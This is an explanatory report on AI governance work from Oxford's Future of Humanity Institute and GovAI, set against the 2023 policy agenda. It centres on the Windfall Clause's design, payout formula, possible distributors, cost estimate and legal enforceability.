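# Oxford AI governance proposals that stayed out of the 2023 policy agenda

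## Who were the Oxford researchers, and what was the 2023 policy agenda?

AI governance is the study of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the effort to improve them. Two organisations that began at the University of Oxford did much to establish the field. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) existed from 2005 to 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started within FHI and left the university in 2021.

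Between about 2014 and 2023 their researchers worked on immediate questions, such as how a company should test a model before releasing it, and on longer-term ones. The longer-term questions included what to do if AI made a few companies enormously rich and how to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field. When governments turned their attention to advanced AI in 2023, they took up testing, reporting and security, but not most of the longer-term work.

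### The two institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from the author and donor James Martin, enough to pay a few people for three years. In Asterisk magazine's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom recalls looking above all for brainpower, and for people willing to work where no clear method existed yet. Anders Sandberg was one of the earliest hires. According to his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its first years, and its largest subject was the ethics of human enhancement.

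AI became the main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which sold very well and brought in money. Up to 2016, about 60% of the institute's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford, and the rest came from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

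FHI could not use much of it. The institute had grown to around 40 staff before the pandemic, but from 2020 the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising, and researchers gradually left. In late 2023, as governments held their first summit on AI safety, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a slow suffocation by faculty bureaucracy, but admits that he writes as an insider and is not unbiased. The university's statement, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution.

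The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a Governance of AI Program. GovAI gives 2018 as its founding date and counts that programme and a Yale group from 2016 as its predecessors, so its own documents trace its work back to different years. It became FHI's largest team.

Sandberg describes the 2021 separation as an escape from the faculty's restrictions. GovAI said in its announcement that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the university would not allow a dual appointment, which the centre needed to keep its Oxford status. GovAI had already been considering the advantages of a nonprofit, including lighter administration, so the two accounts are broadly compatible. One reader of the announcement asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies without a conflict of interest. GovAI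 replied that it would continue to research regulation and that people with a clear conflict would not take part in the relevant decisions. After its relaunch, it said it was taking no money from private companies.

Ben Garfinkel has led GovAI since then. Open Philanthropy was again its largest funder in its early independent years. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) lists Open Philanthropy's May 2023 grant of $3 million under potential risks from advanced AI. GovAI has also thanked Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as an early backer. It drew on a total of $4.2 million in donations in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

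GovAI was not formally part of Oxford University in 2023, but it is still fair to call its work that year Oxford work. When it relaunched, GovAI shared a building with FHI, and Garfinkel ran both GovAI and FHI's own AI governance team. Toby Ord of FHI sat on GovAI's advisory board. The link weakened only when GovAI moved its British office to London, which its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) dates to April 2025. Even then, some people held roles at both GovAI and the university. The acknowledgments in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, list Robert Trager as both co-director of an AI governance initiative at the university and GovAI's lead on international governance.

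"Oxford" therefore covers everything FHI produced and GovAI's work up to its move to London. It also covers joint papers that researchers from either body co-wrote, though many institutions share the credit for those. It does not cover work former staff did after leaving for companies or governments.

### The measures of 2023

The 2023 policy agenda consists of the measures on advanced AI that governments adopted, negotiated or formally proposed during that year. Their usual object was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The main ones came in this order:

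- 29 March: In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, ministers set out five principles for existing regulators to apply.
- July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House voluntary commitments on security testing, sharing information about risks and cybersecurity, as summarised in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).
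- 30 October: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 30 October: The G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the product of talks known as the Hiroshima process.
- 1–2 November: Countries attending the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley Park in England issued a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration.
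- November: Britain launched the first national AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models, and the United States announced its own.
- December: European Union negotiators agreed how the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, would treat general-purpose models, after a late and bitter dispute.

Most of this agenda was not binding. British ministers chose not to put their principles into law at first, saying that hasty legislation would burden businesses, and they ruled out a new regulator. The company commitments and the G7 code were voluntary, and the Bletchley Declaration was a statement of shared views. The AI Act did not become law until 2024.

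The American order was the exception. It rested partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to the US Department of Commerce, the government used those powers to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, and they handed over safety test results, plans to train powerful models and details of their large computing clusters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025.

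The agenda also shifted during the year. In March the British government planned to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a chatbot giving medical advice would raise different issues from the same chatbot summarising an article. By November it had a state body to examine the models. The agenda covered more than safety. The summary of the American order in AGORA (2023), a database of AI policy documents, also mentions competition, privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs.

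### Three kinds of proposal

Much of what the Oxford researchers wrote did not recommend any action. *Advanced AI governance*, a survey of the field, divides the field's work into clarifying the problem, mapping the available options and recommending policies. Its author found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. This matters when comparing the research with the official texts, because a government cannot pass over a recommendation that no one made. Only one of the nine papers that the Future of Humanity Institute lists as its key work on AI governance sets out a scheme for sharing profits.

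The proposals themselves fall into three kinds.

Safety rules are requirements or commitments to test, report on, secure or restrict AI models to prevent harm. The best-known proposal for such rules involving Oxford researchers is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with 24 authors, several of them from GovAI.

A distributive proposal is about who receives the gains from AI. The example is the only profit-sharing scheme on FHI's list. *The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposed in 2020 that an AI company make a binding promise, in advance, to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large.

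A long-horizon proposal starts from superintelligence, or from effects far beyond the systems of its day. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Carl Shulman sketched how a society might go well for both its human and digital members, assuming that some AI systems could develop moral claims of their own.

These kinds of proposal overlap. The Windfall Clause would take effect only after AI had changed the world economy, so it is also a long-term proposal, but it belongs with the distributive ones because it would commit firms to giving money. Similarly, a researcher may favour testing today's models out of fear of superintelligence, but the test is still a safety rule because officials can apply it to existing models.

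The sorting does not show which problems the researchers thought most serious. *AI Governance*, Dafoe's overview of the field, describes four clusters of extreme risk. The first includes inequality, social turbulence and authoritarianism. The other three are war between great powers, the loss of control over AI, and competition that erodes whatever people value. Dafoe also advised the field to favour "scalable governance", meaning solutions to present problems that will stay relevant to extreme ones later. Testing models fits that advice more easily than a promise that depends on profits no company has ever earned, although a company could sign such a promise today.

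### How far an idea got

An idea can get part of the way to becoming government policy, so this report uses five steps to describe how far each one got, rather than calling it "adopted" or "ignored".

1. Published. Researchers set the idea out in a paper, a book or a public post, as O'Keefe and colleagues did with the Windfall Clause.
2. Put to officials. Someone brought the idea to people in government through a consultation reply, a briefing or testimony. GovAI used all of these routes in 2023, and its economist Anton Korinek gave evidence to a US Senate forum on AI and jobs.
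3. Named in an official text. A government document contains the idea in recognisable form. The British white paper did this for the "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out new products, which Sir Patrick Vallance had recommended.
4. Given a concrete measure. A government created a body or a programme, or obtained a specific commitment, that puts the idea into practice. State testing of advanced models reached this step with the British AI Safety Institute.
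5. Made binding. A law or order compels someone to comply, as the American order did with its reporting duty.

The steps measure how far an idea progressed, but not who was responsible. Many people besides the Oxford researchers, and some of the companies themselves, wanted companies to test their models, so a resemblance between an Oxford paper and an official measure is weak evidence of influence on its own. An idea can also skip steps or move back, as the reporting duty did when the order was revoked.

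Step three needs a stricter test for distributive proposals, because official documents on AI are full of general statements about its benefits. The British white paper, for instance, refers to maximising the technology's economic and social benefits. Such a phrase, or a promise of "benefits for all", does not count as naming a distributive scheme, let alone adopting one, because it does not specify who has to pay or what anyone is owed. A government could believe it was keeping such a promise while it waited for AI to make goods cheaper and medicine better. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, specifies a payer (the company) and a trigger (its profits). An official text reaches step three on distribution only when it names a specific transfer, whether of money, shares, access to AI or the means to build it, and makes clear who would give it and who would get it.

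## How was the Windfall Clause meant to work?

The Windfall Clause started as a short passage in a book about superintelligence. Six years later it had become a draft scheme with thresholds, rates and an estimate of what signing would cost a company.

### From *Superintelligence* to the 2020 report

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle, a moral norm under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted a norm that researchers and companies could adopt straight away, without negotiating a formal agreement or speeding up the technology.

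Bostrom suggested that a company could satisfy the principle and still make a profit by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would receive profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Anything above that would go to all of humanity, either in equal shares or by some other universal moral standard. He applied the same idea to countries, so that a state whose output passed, say, 90% of the world's would share the excess evenly with everyone.

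Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because any one firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling, and managers and investors do not usually plan around such small chances. If a firm did reach it and kept its word, everyone would share in most of the gains. He imagined that a law or treaty might later replace the voluntary promise. He also admitted that someone would have to turn his vague wording into requirements that outsiders could check.

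FHI then left the idea undeveloped for about four years. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that people at FHI liked the idea but had not pursued it because they were unsure whether a company could legally sign. Directors have a duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and giving away a fortune might breach it. In the summer of 2018, FHI asked O'Keefe, then an intern, to look into the law. He concluded that a company could sign, then took up the harder question of what it should sign. *Windfall clause*, an online reference entry that credits Bostrom with the original idea, lists a talk O'Keefe gave on the subject in June 2019.

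The full report came out in January 2020, with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe as co-authors. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which was one of the report's five funders and a possible signatory to the clause.

"The Windfall Clause" (2020) kept Bostrom's name for the idea but changed the formula. Bostrom would have had a company give away all profit above $1 trillion, so a company with a profit of $5 trillion would have given away $4 trillion. Under the 2020 formula, a company with the same profit in 2060 might owe about $490 billion, because the share it owes rises in steps and depends on the size of the world economy. Large payments start at a similar level of profit in both versions, since Bostrom's $1 trillion was about 1.2% of the world's output in 2018 and the 2020 threshold is 1%.

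### Four reasons for sharing a windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues began with the concern that AI could leave many people unable to earn a living, even though they expected it to make the world much richer overall. Whether this happens depends a lot on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace human work with machine work. When it is below 1, people and machines complement each other and wages rise as automation spreads. When it is above 1, employers switch to machines, and the share of income that goes to wages falls.

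Unlike earlier technologies, one that could do nearly every job might leave people without other valuable things to do, and they could become unemployable through no fault of their own. Poor countries that hope to industrialise by offering cheap labour would also lose that chance if factories no longer needed it. *The Windfall Clause* says that experts disagree about all this. The proposal did not depend on who was right, because a company that never earned a windfall would never owe much.

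Wealth could also become more concentrated even if most people kept their jobs. Automation tends to move income from workers to company owners, a small group living mostly in a few countries. AI might then concentrate ownership further, because large digital firms often have lower costs than small ones, and a company whose systems can apply skills from one field to another has a reason to enter many industries at once. O'Keefe and colleagues objected to extreme inequality because many people think it wrong in itself, an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and great wealth can buy political power.

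*The Windfall Clause* concedes that AI might not produce a single giant company. If AI skills turn out not to transfer well between fields, each industry could end up with its own monopoly. The clause would handle that badly because it applies to each company separately. Fifty companies that each earned 0.1% of the world's output would together take 5% of it and owe nothing.

The clause was also meant to make the transition to advanced AI calmer. Someone who lost a job to automation could draw on the shared profits as what the paper called "unemployability insurance". People and governments who expected to gain from advanced AI would have less reason to take drastic steps to stop or seize it. The clause would also give everyone a concrete proposal to debate before some had become very rich and others resentful.

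The clause was also intended to show which companies were sincere about their ethical commitments. By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, and critics dismissed some as "ethics washing". A binding promise to pay is easier to check than a principle. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe said the clause would make a company's commitment to the common good a testable hypothesis.

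There is a tension in this last reason, because O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a costly signal of good intent but also argue that it would be cheap. Both can be true only for a company that believes it has a real chance of a windfall. Signing costs nothing for a company with no such prospect, so it shows very little of its intent.

### The formula

The windfall function is the formula that sets what a signatory owes at each level of profit. It compares the company's yearly profit with gross world product (GWP), the total yearly economic output of all countries. Profit here means income before income tax, including the profits of subsidiaries. Windfall profits are yearly profits of at least about 1% of GWP.

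O'Keefe and colleagues offered one version of the function as an illustration, and stressed that the best version might look quite different. It works like income tax, with a higher rate on each slice of profit:

- 0% on profits up to 0.1% of GWP
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10% of GWP
- 50% on profits above 10% of GWP

The same rule can be written as a set of equations. Let p be the company's profit as a percentage of GWP. The amount it owes, also as a percentage of GWP, is then:

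- 0, if p is 0.1 or less
- 0.01 × (p − 0.1), if p is between 0.1 and 1
- 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1), if p is between 1 and 10
- 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10), if p is above 10

In the simpler of the report's two examples, a company has profits equal to 2% of gross world product (GWP). It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profits above 1% of GWP. The last two amounts are 0.009% and 0.2% of GWP, so the company owes 0.209% of GWP in total, about a tenth of its profit.

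In the other example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (an OECD forecast, in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, which is more than the approximately $428 billion Americans gave to charity in 2018.

Ninety-five percent of that money comes from profit above 1% of GWP, so the amount owed depends heavily on the size of the world economy. AI powerful enough to earn one company $5 trillion would probably make the rest of the world richer too. If GWP in 2060 were twice the forecast, $5 trillion would be just under 1% of it, and the company would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues note that advanced AI could push GWP above the forecast, but they set the problem aside to keep the example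 simple.

The table applies the formula at other levels of profit.

| Profit, as a share of GWP | Amount owed, as a share of GWP | Amount owed, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 0.809% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34.0% |

The 1% rate would require nothing unusual, since a typical large American company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity. The 20% rate is just below the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%, and a signatory would pay it on top of tax. The 50% rate, which applies to profits above 10% of GWP, is there mostly for completeness. Even with a generous profit margin of 20%, a company would need sales equal to half of everything the world produces to reach that level.

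O'Keefe and colleagues set six criteria for any windfall function:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily tell what a company owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy, so that ordinary growth does not turn a normal profit into a windfall.
- Adequacy: the sums are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivated the clause.
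- Pre-windfall commitment: the company makes small payments on the way up, which tests the system and helps to show that it meant to be bound.
- Incentive alignment: the company is always better off earning more.
- Competitiveness: the company does not fall far behind rivals that have not signed.

Bostrom's original version fails on incentive alignment, because a company that gives away everything above a ceiling gains nothing by earning more. Under the 2020 formula, it would keep 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit above 1% of gross world product, before tax, and 50 cents above 10%. But the rate still jumps from 1% to 20% at the 1% threshold, which gives the company a new reason to spend money on things it does not need or to book profits in another year. It faces no sudden charge, because the higher rate applies only to profits above the threshold.

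The authors listed several other designs. A company could hand over shares instead of cash, or cap what each investor can earn, as OpenAI did at the time by limiting its first investors to one hundred times their stake. O'Keefe soon leaned towards a trigger based on a company's market value. He said in the interview that companies have many ways to make profits look smaller, but much less reason to push down their own share price.

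### Who would owe money today?

When the report came out, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm that would have owed anything. The formula counts all of a company's profits, whether or not they come from AI. Aramco's 2018 profits were about $111 billion, or 0.13% of gross world product, which put it above the first threshold, and it would have owed around $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion, well below the threshold.

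$120 trillion is a reasonable round figure for gross world product in 2026. At that level, a company would start to owe money once its annual pre-tax profit passed $120 billion, and it would reach windfall profits at $1.2 trillion.

Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is over the lower threshold. Its net income (profit after tax) was $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Operating income is closer to the pre-tax measure that the clause uses, and AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) puts it at $77.5 billion, up 115% from a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total $310 billion, or about 0.26% of GWP. Nvidia would owe $1.9 billion, which is 1% of the $190 billion above the threshold.

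The true bill for the past year would be smaller, because Nvidia's profits have been growing fast. Its operating income in the same quarter of 2025 was about $36 billion. If no quarter since then fell below that, operating income over the last four quarters was at least $185 billion, and the company would owe at least $650 million. The guess about GWP matters much less, because an error of $10 trillion would change the bill by only $100 million.

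Nvidia would owe less than 1% of its profit under the clause. To reach windfall profits, which start at 1% of gross world product, it would have to earn almost four times as much as it does at its latest pace. The Future of Life Institute likewise estimates that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of that threshold.

Under the same test, another large technology company with a pre-tax profit of $150 billion would owe $300 million, and one with $100 billion would owe nothing. An AI laboratory that still runs at a loss would also owe nothing, however fast its sales were growing. A trigger based on market value could require such a laboratory to pay, but O'Keefe and colleagues saw it as a drawback that a company might owe money in a year when it had made no profit.

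Nvidia's case also shows a gap in the plan, which was meant for companies that build or use powerful AI systems. Nvidia's data centre business, which sells the hardware behind those systems, brings in about 93% of its revenue. If only the AI laboratories had signed, the clause would collect nothing from one of the companies that have profited most from AI so far.

### Who would receive the money?

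The report specifies who would pay in much more detail than who would receive the money. The company would owe the money to a distributor, which would spend the donated profits or pass them on. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a distributor to use money effectively, resist corruption, have some claim to speak for the people it served and be acceptable to the companies. They admitted that these aims can conflict. For example, a panel of experts may spend money well even though the people it serves didn't choose it. In an appendix they sketched three possible distributors, and said the final arrangement might use one of them, all of them or something else.

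The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would use the best available evidence to find the projects that improved human welfare most per dollar. Much of the sketch is about preventing anyone from capturing the fund. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly helped their own country. There could be secret votes and a limit on what any single country received. Outside parties could also have a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose, an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. Usually only a state's attorney general can bring such a case against an American charity, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

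The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. It could pay out cash or invest for people not yet born, and the beneficiaries could hold its trustees to account in court. O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he had worked out the idea with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of that institute. He thought a single trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to manage, and suggested one for every 100,000 people or so, which would mean about 80,000 trusts.

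The AI for Good Fund would use the money to apply AI to humanitarian problems, guided by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of targets in areas such as poverty, health and the environment. An oversight body would finance specialised teams, or "pods", for fields such as health, environmental science and infrastructure. It could merge, split or close them depending on how well they did. Its board might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. The companies would have a clear role, because the pods would need their expertise.

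The choice between these designs matters a great deal because an equal split would give each person little. Shared among eight billion people, the $488 billion in the report's main example comes to $61 each per year. That would help someone in extreme poverty, but nobody could live on it after losing a job in a rich country. Even if one company earned 10% of GWP, a level the report treats as hardly imaginable, the trust would pay only about $600 per person. The "unemployability insurance" would therefore need either many signatories with enormous profits or a distributor that sent most of the money to particular people. An expert fund could do that, but it would have to decide on everyone else's behalf who needed the money most.

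O'Keefe recognised that a body with this much to spend would be more like a branch of government than a charity. He called the question of what to do with the money a huge area for further work. *The Windfall Clause* also predicted long negotiations over distribution, both before and after any real version of the clause took effect.

### What would the promise have cost?

The argument for signing the Windfall Clause depended on an estimate of how much a company's promise was worth when it signed. O'Keefe and colleagues give the calculation in both the full report and a short conference version.

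*The Windfall Clause* imagines a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning a $5 trillion profit by 2060 and a 99% chance of never earning enough to trigger the clause, odds the paper describes as optimistic. If the company succeeds, it owes $488.12 billion every year from 2060, forever. Future money is worth less than money today, so the paper discounts these payments by 10% a year, roughly what it costs an internet software company to raise capital.

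The report applies the discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The first payment is 41 years away, so the sum in billions of dollars is:

488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = 488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ 64.9

A 1% chance of owing $64.9 billion has an expected cost of about $649 million.

This is not the usual method. Someone who wants a 10% return divides by 1.1 for each year, because $1 invested today grows to $1.10 in a year. Multiplying by 0.9 is the same as dividing by 1.11, so the report in effect uses a rate of 11.1%. The difference looks trivial, but it compounds over 41 years. The usual method gives:

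488.12 × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + 1/1.1⁴³ + …) ≈ 107.9

The expected cost is then about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

The error does distort one comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues compared their $649 million with the gifts of Gilead Sciences, a drug company that was the largest corporate donor of 2015. Gilead gave the equivalent of $414 million in 2010 dollars, so they concluded that the clause would cost only about 60% more than Gilead gave. With the usual method, it would cost about 160% more.

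But the comparison already made the clause look too expensive, because it set one year of Gilead's giving against the value of every payment a signatory might ever make. At a 10% discount rate, an obligation worth $1.08 billion today is equivalent to giving away about $100 million a year forever, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave in 2015. The arithmetic error therefore does not undermine the main argument that a large company could afford to sign.

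The assumptions affect the estimate more than the slip does. The payments are in constant 2010 dollars, but a market cost of capital normally includes an allowance for inflation. Subtracting 2% for inflation would raise the expected cost to about $2.8 billion. The expected cost also rises in proportion to the odds, so a company with a 10% chance of the windfall faces ten times the expected cost of one with a 1% chance.

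### Why the promise had to come early

*The Windfall Clause* urges companies to sign early because the expected cost is low while a windfall is still distant and unlikely. Suppose a company were ten years from a windfall instead of 41, and had a 10% chance of getting there instead of 1%. With the same yearly payments, the expected cost would rise from $1.08 billion to about $207 billion, nearly 200 times as much. Directors who might have signed at the lower cost, for good publicity or to please their staff, would find the higher one very hard to justify to shareholders.

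O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive and wrote that "the clock is ticking". The short version of their paper says in its definition that the clause should be in effect before any individual company has a serious prospect of extremely large profits. In 2020 the leaders of several AI companies were saying that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. O'Keefe and colleagues took that as a good sign, but thought attitudes could change once a company expected such profits.

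Uncertainty about who would win also makes fair terms easier to agree on. O'Keefe compared this to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thought that if countries had negotiated before the Industrial Revolution, without knowing which of them would industrialise first, they would probably have chosen to share the gains more equally. John Rawls argued that people behind the veil would do the best they could for whoever ended up worst off, while John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise the average person's expected welfare. O'Keefe found Harsanyi more convincing, though either view favours more sharing than there was after the Industrial Revolution.

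A company that had already earned a windfall would also have vast resources to lobby against a new tax or fight its obligations in court. An early promise would at least put those obligations in writing while the company was still an ordinary size. The small payments due on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP would then give the company practice at complying and the distributor time to set up its procedures before large sums were due.

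Signing early also has a drawback, because the companies least likely to earn a windfall expect to give up the least and so have the least reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted this and used it to reassure companies that feared signing would look boastful. They argued that if directors are doing their duty to shareholders, signing suggests that they do not expect enormous profits soon.

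## Would AI companies have signed the clause, and could it have been enforced?

The case for an early promise depends on whether directors may lawfully make one and whether a court would still enforce it against the company decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues examined both questions mainly under the law of Delaware, where more big American corporations are registered than in any other state.

### Could directors lawfully sign?

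A Delaware company may give money to charity, but its directors must use that power in the company's interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors' decisions, even when the benefit is as vague as goodwill. A gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware judges use the federal tax code as a guide, and it lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the two sides' estimates of a company's gifts to a museum ranged from 7% to 17% of its net income. The court approved the gifts without settling the figure.

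A company that triggered the Windfall Clause could easily exceed that 10% guide. Under the illustrative formula, the payment passes 10% of profit once the company earns about 1.9% of gross world product (GWP). O'Keefe and colleagues answered that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, not its eventual cost.

"The Windfall Clause" compares signing the clause to granting stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then worth about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody thinks the grant was unlawful, because the options were worth little when granted.

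The comparison is a good one, but it only helps a company that signs early, while the promise is still cheap.

Directors also need to expect some benefit for the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested goodwill, easier recruitment and protection from hostile governments. They cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Their precedent for political risk was Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, which made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

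Chinese company law includes a provision that companies "bear social responsibilities", which seemed even more favorable to the clause, but the provision is aspirational and courts do not enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues also stressed that none of them was an expert on Chinese law.

### Would the promise bind the company?

Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to give money away, because a contract normally requires each side to provide something, known as consideration. To meet this requirement, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the distributor take on duties of its own, such as publicising the company's generosity. Even without such duties, the promise might be binding. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a promise to donate to charity is binding without proof that anyone relied on it. California and New York require that proof, but a distributor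 could provide it by showing that it had already set itself up to receive the money.

A shareholder who waited until hundreds of billions of dollars were leaving the company to ask a judge to stop the payments would almost certainly be too late. Delaware courts generally allow three years from the original decision to bring a claim that directors breached their duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder who sued in 1990 over a 1986 shipping contract argued that every new payment was a new wrong, but the court disagreed. A company that signed the clause in 2020 would therefore have been fairly safe from its shareholders by 2023, long before a windfall gave them any reason to sue.

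This is the strongest part of the legal case, though O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that a court might depart from precedent for such a novel contract. It also addresses only a company that wants to keep its promise despite shareholders' objections, which is an easier problem than a company that wants to escape its promise.

### How might a signatory escape?

Some ways of avoiding the clause look easy to block. A company might book its profits in a subsidiary or sister company that never signed, but the clause could bind the parent company and count every subsidiary's profits, wherever they were earned. A company might instead quickly pay the money to shareholders as dividends, but the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company accounts for its debts, and a binding clause creates a debt.

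Selling the AI is more difficult. Suppose a company owns AI assets worth $3 trillion, and the clause takes two-thirds of what they earn. If the company keeps the assets, shareholders can expect $1 trillion. If it sells them to a firm outside the clause for $2.4 trillion, the sale price counts as profit, the clause takes two-thirds of it, and shareholders get $800 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that a sale makes sense only at a price that leaves the distributor no worse off.

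That reply depends on the buyer paying the full value. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's forum post on how the clause would fare under English law, describes a sale in which the buyer pays less. A large shareholder privately believes that one business unit is about to produce a windfall, but the market doesn't. The shareholder pushes the company to sell the unit to a firm that has not signed the clause, take payment in that firm's shares, and pass them on to its own shareholders. If the unit sells for $50 billion, the gain is well below the roughly $120 billion at which payments under the clause would begin in 2026. A company with no other large profits would owe nothing, and its shareholders would share in the coming windfall through their stake in the buyer.

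To undo the deal, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth far more than its price, that the company knew or should have known this, and that the buyer acted in bad faith.

More broadly, the student complained that English courts offer weak remedies when a company breaks its promise before the windfall arrives. Judges can award damages for the loss of a chance of future income, unless the chance was only "remote speculation". They can also order a company to keep its promise, but generally not when they think damages are enough, when the other side gave nothing in return, or when the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party. A company close to a windfall could then weigh the certain cost of paying against the chance of losing in court, and would usually find it cheaper to break the promise.

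The Delaware argument could make the clause harder to enforce. Directors may sign because a windfall is so unlikely, but if the company later breaks its promise, its lawyers can use the same unlikelihood to argue that the distributor has lost nothing worth compensating. The student suggested that both sides declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. An English court might strike that out as a penalty, and in Delaware the declaration could help a shareholder show that the directors had given away something valuable.

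A more promising repair would be for the clause to pay out in a special class of shares. A judge would be more likely to order the company to hand these over, because the distributor could not buy them anywhere else. The student did not see the same difficulty with overdue payments, because profits the company has already reported are not speculative. O'Keefe gave feedback on the post, which ends by urging people interested in AI policy to have much less confidence in the clause. The student warned that the post might contain mistakes and recommended asking an experienced barrister.

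### Could anyone restrain a company that rich?

A company that earned a windfall could also spend an enormous amount on lawyers. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this point in a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe published in 2022 as *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*. In Leike's example, a company that makes $11 trillion in a year would rationally spend up to $10 trillion to get out of its obligation. The people drafting the clause, working before any windfall exists, might have a millionth of that, or $10 million.

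Leike found no close precedent. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims.

Leike's $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original version, in which a company gives up all profit above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 formula, with GWP at $120 trillion, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion. That lowers the ratio to 200,000 to one, which is still worrying.

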